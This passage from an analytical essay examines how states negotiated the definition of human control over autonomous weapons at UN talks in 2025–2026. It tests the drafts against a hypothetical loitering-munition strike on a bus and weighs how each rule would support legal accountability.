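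Diplomats removed more wording on the final day. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report, summarises a Washington Post investigation into a closed session where American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text. They removed requirements that the weapons operate predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review AI-selected targets before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) emphasises the removal of the target-review requirement.

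Read literally, a duty to review each target would have prohibited the munitions in the bus case, because nobody can review a vehicle that the software selects after launch. The closest provision in the December draft only requires a human to assess the legal obligations, especially regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions, and a commander could do that while planning. The deleted clause may therefore have been less strict than it appears in the news summaries.

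The loss of the predictability and reliability requirements may matter more. They were among the few requirements in the text that engineers could test, and in August the ICRC had called them essential to meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the final report does not reflect all the progress the Group had made, but is still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

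### The American formula

Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, is the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so only humans can fill the role it reserves for operators.

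A weapon can satisfy this requirement if commanders are able to exercise judgment when they use it, even if a particular commander doesn't. The munitions in the bus case let the commander choose the target type, the area and the duration, so their design might well comply. A prosecutor would need another rule to show that the commander chose badly. The Lieber Institute reads the directive as also requiring that people be able to intervene and override when necessary, but this is not in the formula itself.

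The best American argument against a single threshold for human input is that weapons and the places they are used vary. A system that defends a base against incoming drones has seconds to react and may need little human input during the attack, while a loitering munition over a city may need a great deal. A single threshold would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. This objection is good, but it is weaker against a list of separate rules for different weapons and places, such as the one Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, because rules can vary with the context and still be precise.

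American delegates also argue that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, and that fixed standards would hamper forces whose enemies ignore those standards. In March they proposed replacing the Chair's phrase with "good faith human judgement and care". "Good faith" concerns honesty, so a commander who sincerely believed that the munitions were reliable would meet that standard. "Care" is more demanding, since a commander who never asked about errors could be honest and still careless. The proposal would therefore be of some use to a court if "care" kept its ordinary legal meaning and "good faith" did not become an excuse for ignorance.

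In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September, according to 谭. Several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble the clauses removed in Geneva, which suggests that the United States objected less to the content of those safeguards than to accepting them from an international body. However, the revised directive may drop them too.

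### Russia, China and the Red Cross

Russia agrees that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants states to decide its "specific forms and methods". Its main argument against further restrictions is that existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons and is enough. That law does apply, but lawyers disagree about how much control it requires. Russia adds that autonomous weapons have advantages that could reduce harm in war. If that is true, it is a reason to permit accurate weapons, but not much of a reason to let every state judge its own controls. Under the Russian approach, a court might be able to ask only whether the armed forces had followed their own rules.

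China welcomed the Group's report and said it supports developing rules within the Convention, through negotiations that lead to a mutually acceptable mandate. The argument for emphasizing consensus is that a precise rule does little good if the armed forces most likely to use the weapons reject it. China has said more about how to define autonomous weapons than about how much control to require. One characteristic on its 2018 list was that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started. If a treaty covered only such weapons, a manufacturer could escape even a very strict control rule by adding an off switch.

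The ICRC wants more detailed rules. In its August paper, written before the final cuts, it urged states to keep the specific measures listed under human judgment and control, and to add two rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it fears that police forces or criminals would acquire them. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships.

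The second rule would have done little to protect the bus. The commander restricted the munitions to armoured vehicles, but the software still flagged 2% of civilian vehicles. A rule about permitted targets protects civilians when an object's legal status changes, but civilians also need protection from a machine that misidentifies the object.

Austria argued for precision by warning against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The warning bears directly on accountability because, in a joint operation, the official who approved the munitions might work for one state and the commander for another. If each state had its own idea of appropriate control, each could meet its own standard while assuming the other had dealt with the error rate.

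### The five questions

The December draft shows the Chair's approach in the most detail:

| Question | December 2025 draft | Left to each state |
|---|---|---|
| Who had control? | "A human" assesses the law, within a responsible chain of command | Which person, and whether one person must know all the relevant facts |
| When? | Across the weapon's whole life cycle | Whether anyone must judge each strike |
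| Over what? | Types of targets, duration, area, number of engagements and their effects | How large each of these may be |
| How much? | Enough for users to anticipate and control the effects "adequately" | The acceptable rate of error |
| How could it be proved? | Testing, legal reviews and internal investigations | What to record and who may see it |

The munitions in the bus case would satisfy most of the draft's measures because they have a set area, a time limit and a defined type of target. The draft calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so munitions that nobody can recall would meet this measure if they destroyed themselves after two hours. The draft also bars a system from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example through learning in the field, but software that stopped learning before launch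 does not do this. Whether the mission complied would depend almost entirely on how the word "adequately" is interpreted.

Suppose one commander sends ten munitions with the software on its looser setting, and another sends three with it on the stricter one. If each munition destroys one flagged vehicle at random, and errors are independent, the first mission has about a 97% chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle and the second about 13%. Both commanders have limited the number of engagements and can predict these risks equally well. The draft sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so a court would have to rely on the existing rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

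The draft is stronger on proof than on quantity. States "must" have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have broken the law, and they should test weapons in realistic simulations. In the transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), Mexico went further, arguing that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat and welcoming requirements of explainability and traceability. Investigators would learn far more about the bus from an error rate measured in smoke and heavy traffic than from one measured on an empty range. But in an internal investigation the state examines itself, and the draft does not require it to share the results with the victims' families.

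### How missing control could be a breach in itself

An earlier version of the rolling text went further than the December draft. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it would have prohibited using autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgment. Using such a weapon would break this rule even if it caused no harm.

In a treaty, the rule would work like this:

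1. The treaty prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon without a specified form of control.
2. A state's armed forces launch munitions that lack it.
3. The launch counts as the state's own conduct, because its regular forces carried it out.
4. The state is in breach from that moment, even if the munitions circle for two hours and strike nothing.

Under the ICRC's reading of existing law, launching the munitions might already be unlawful, but a claimant would have to show that the user could reasonably have expected civilian vehicles to trigger them. Under the new rule, the claimant would only have to show that the required control was missing, without establishing whether a software fault, smoke or enemy deception had caused the strike.

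Compensation would still require a causal link between the missing control and the deaths. If the treaty required an operator to approve each strike, the state could argue that a hurried operator would have approved the strike on the bus anyway. The breach would not make anyone criminally liable unless states also created an offence with its own mental element.

The rule's usefulness would depend on how it defines control. A ban on more than three strikes without a new human decision would be easy to check against the munitions' records. If the rule instead banned strikes without "context-appropriate" control, the parties would first have to argue about what was appropriate. A fixed limit might be too broad, however, because it could also prohibit a ship's crew from using interceptors to destroy a fourth missile over an empty sea.

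By December the Chair's draft no longer contained the prohibition in that form. Human judgment and control was "needed", and states "should" ensure it through the listed measures. The draft did prohibit using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires, and a state could breach that rule without killing anyone. But that standard is existing law, so the prohibition adds little to what a claimant could already argue. Turkey likewise insisted that even the paragraphs of the adopted report containing "must" only reflect obligations each state already has.

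### The November 2026 Review Conference

The Group's report went to the Convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. A committee chair, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, had proposed negotiating a treaty, with a "draft protocol" to be ready by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A protocol to the Convention legally binds the states that join it.

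Most states supported the goal, but the Convention works by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened over the final night. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and then an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that last phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

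According to Jurist, delegates approved a draft final document that gives the Group a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Three days earlier, the ICRC was still calling on states to preserve "meaningful human control", the phrase that the Group's drafts had replaced.

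States have not decided whether the draft rules will be legally binding, and this also affects how they define control. They may accept more precise wording in a non-binding framework, but a claimant could not rely on it as an obligation. If they expect a binding protocol, they have more reason to keep vague words such as "appropriate" and "adequately", and any one state can block more precise wording because decisions require consensus.
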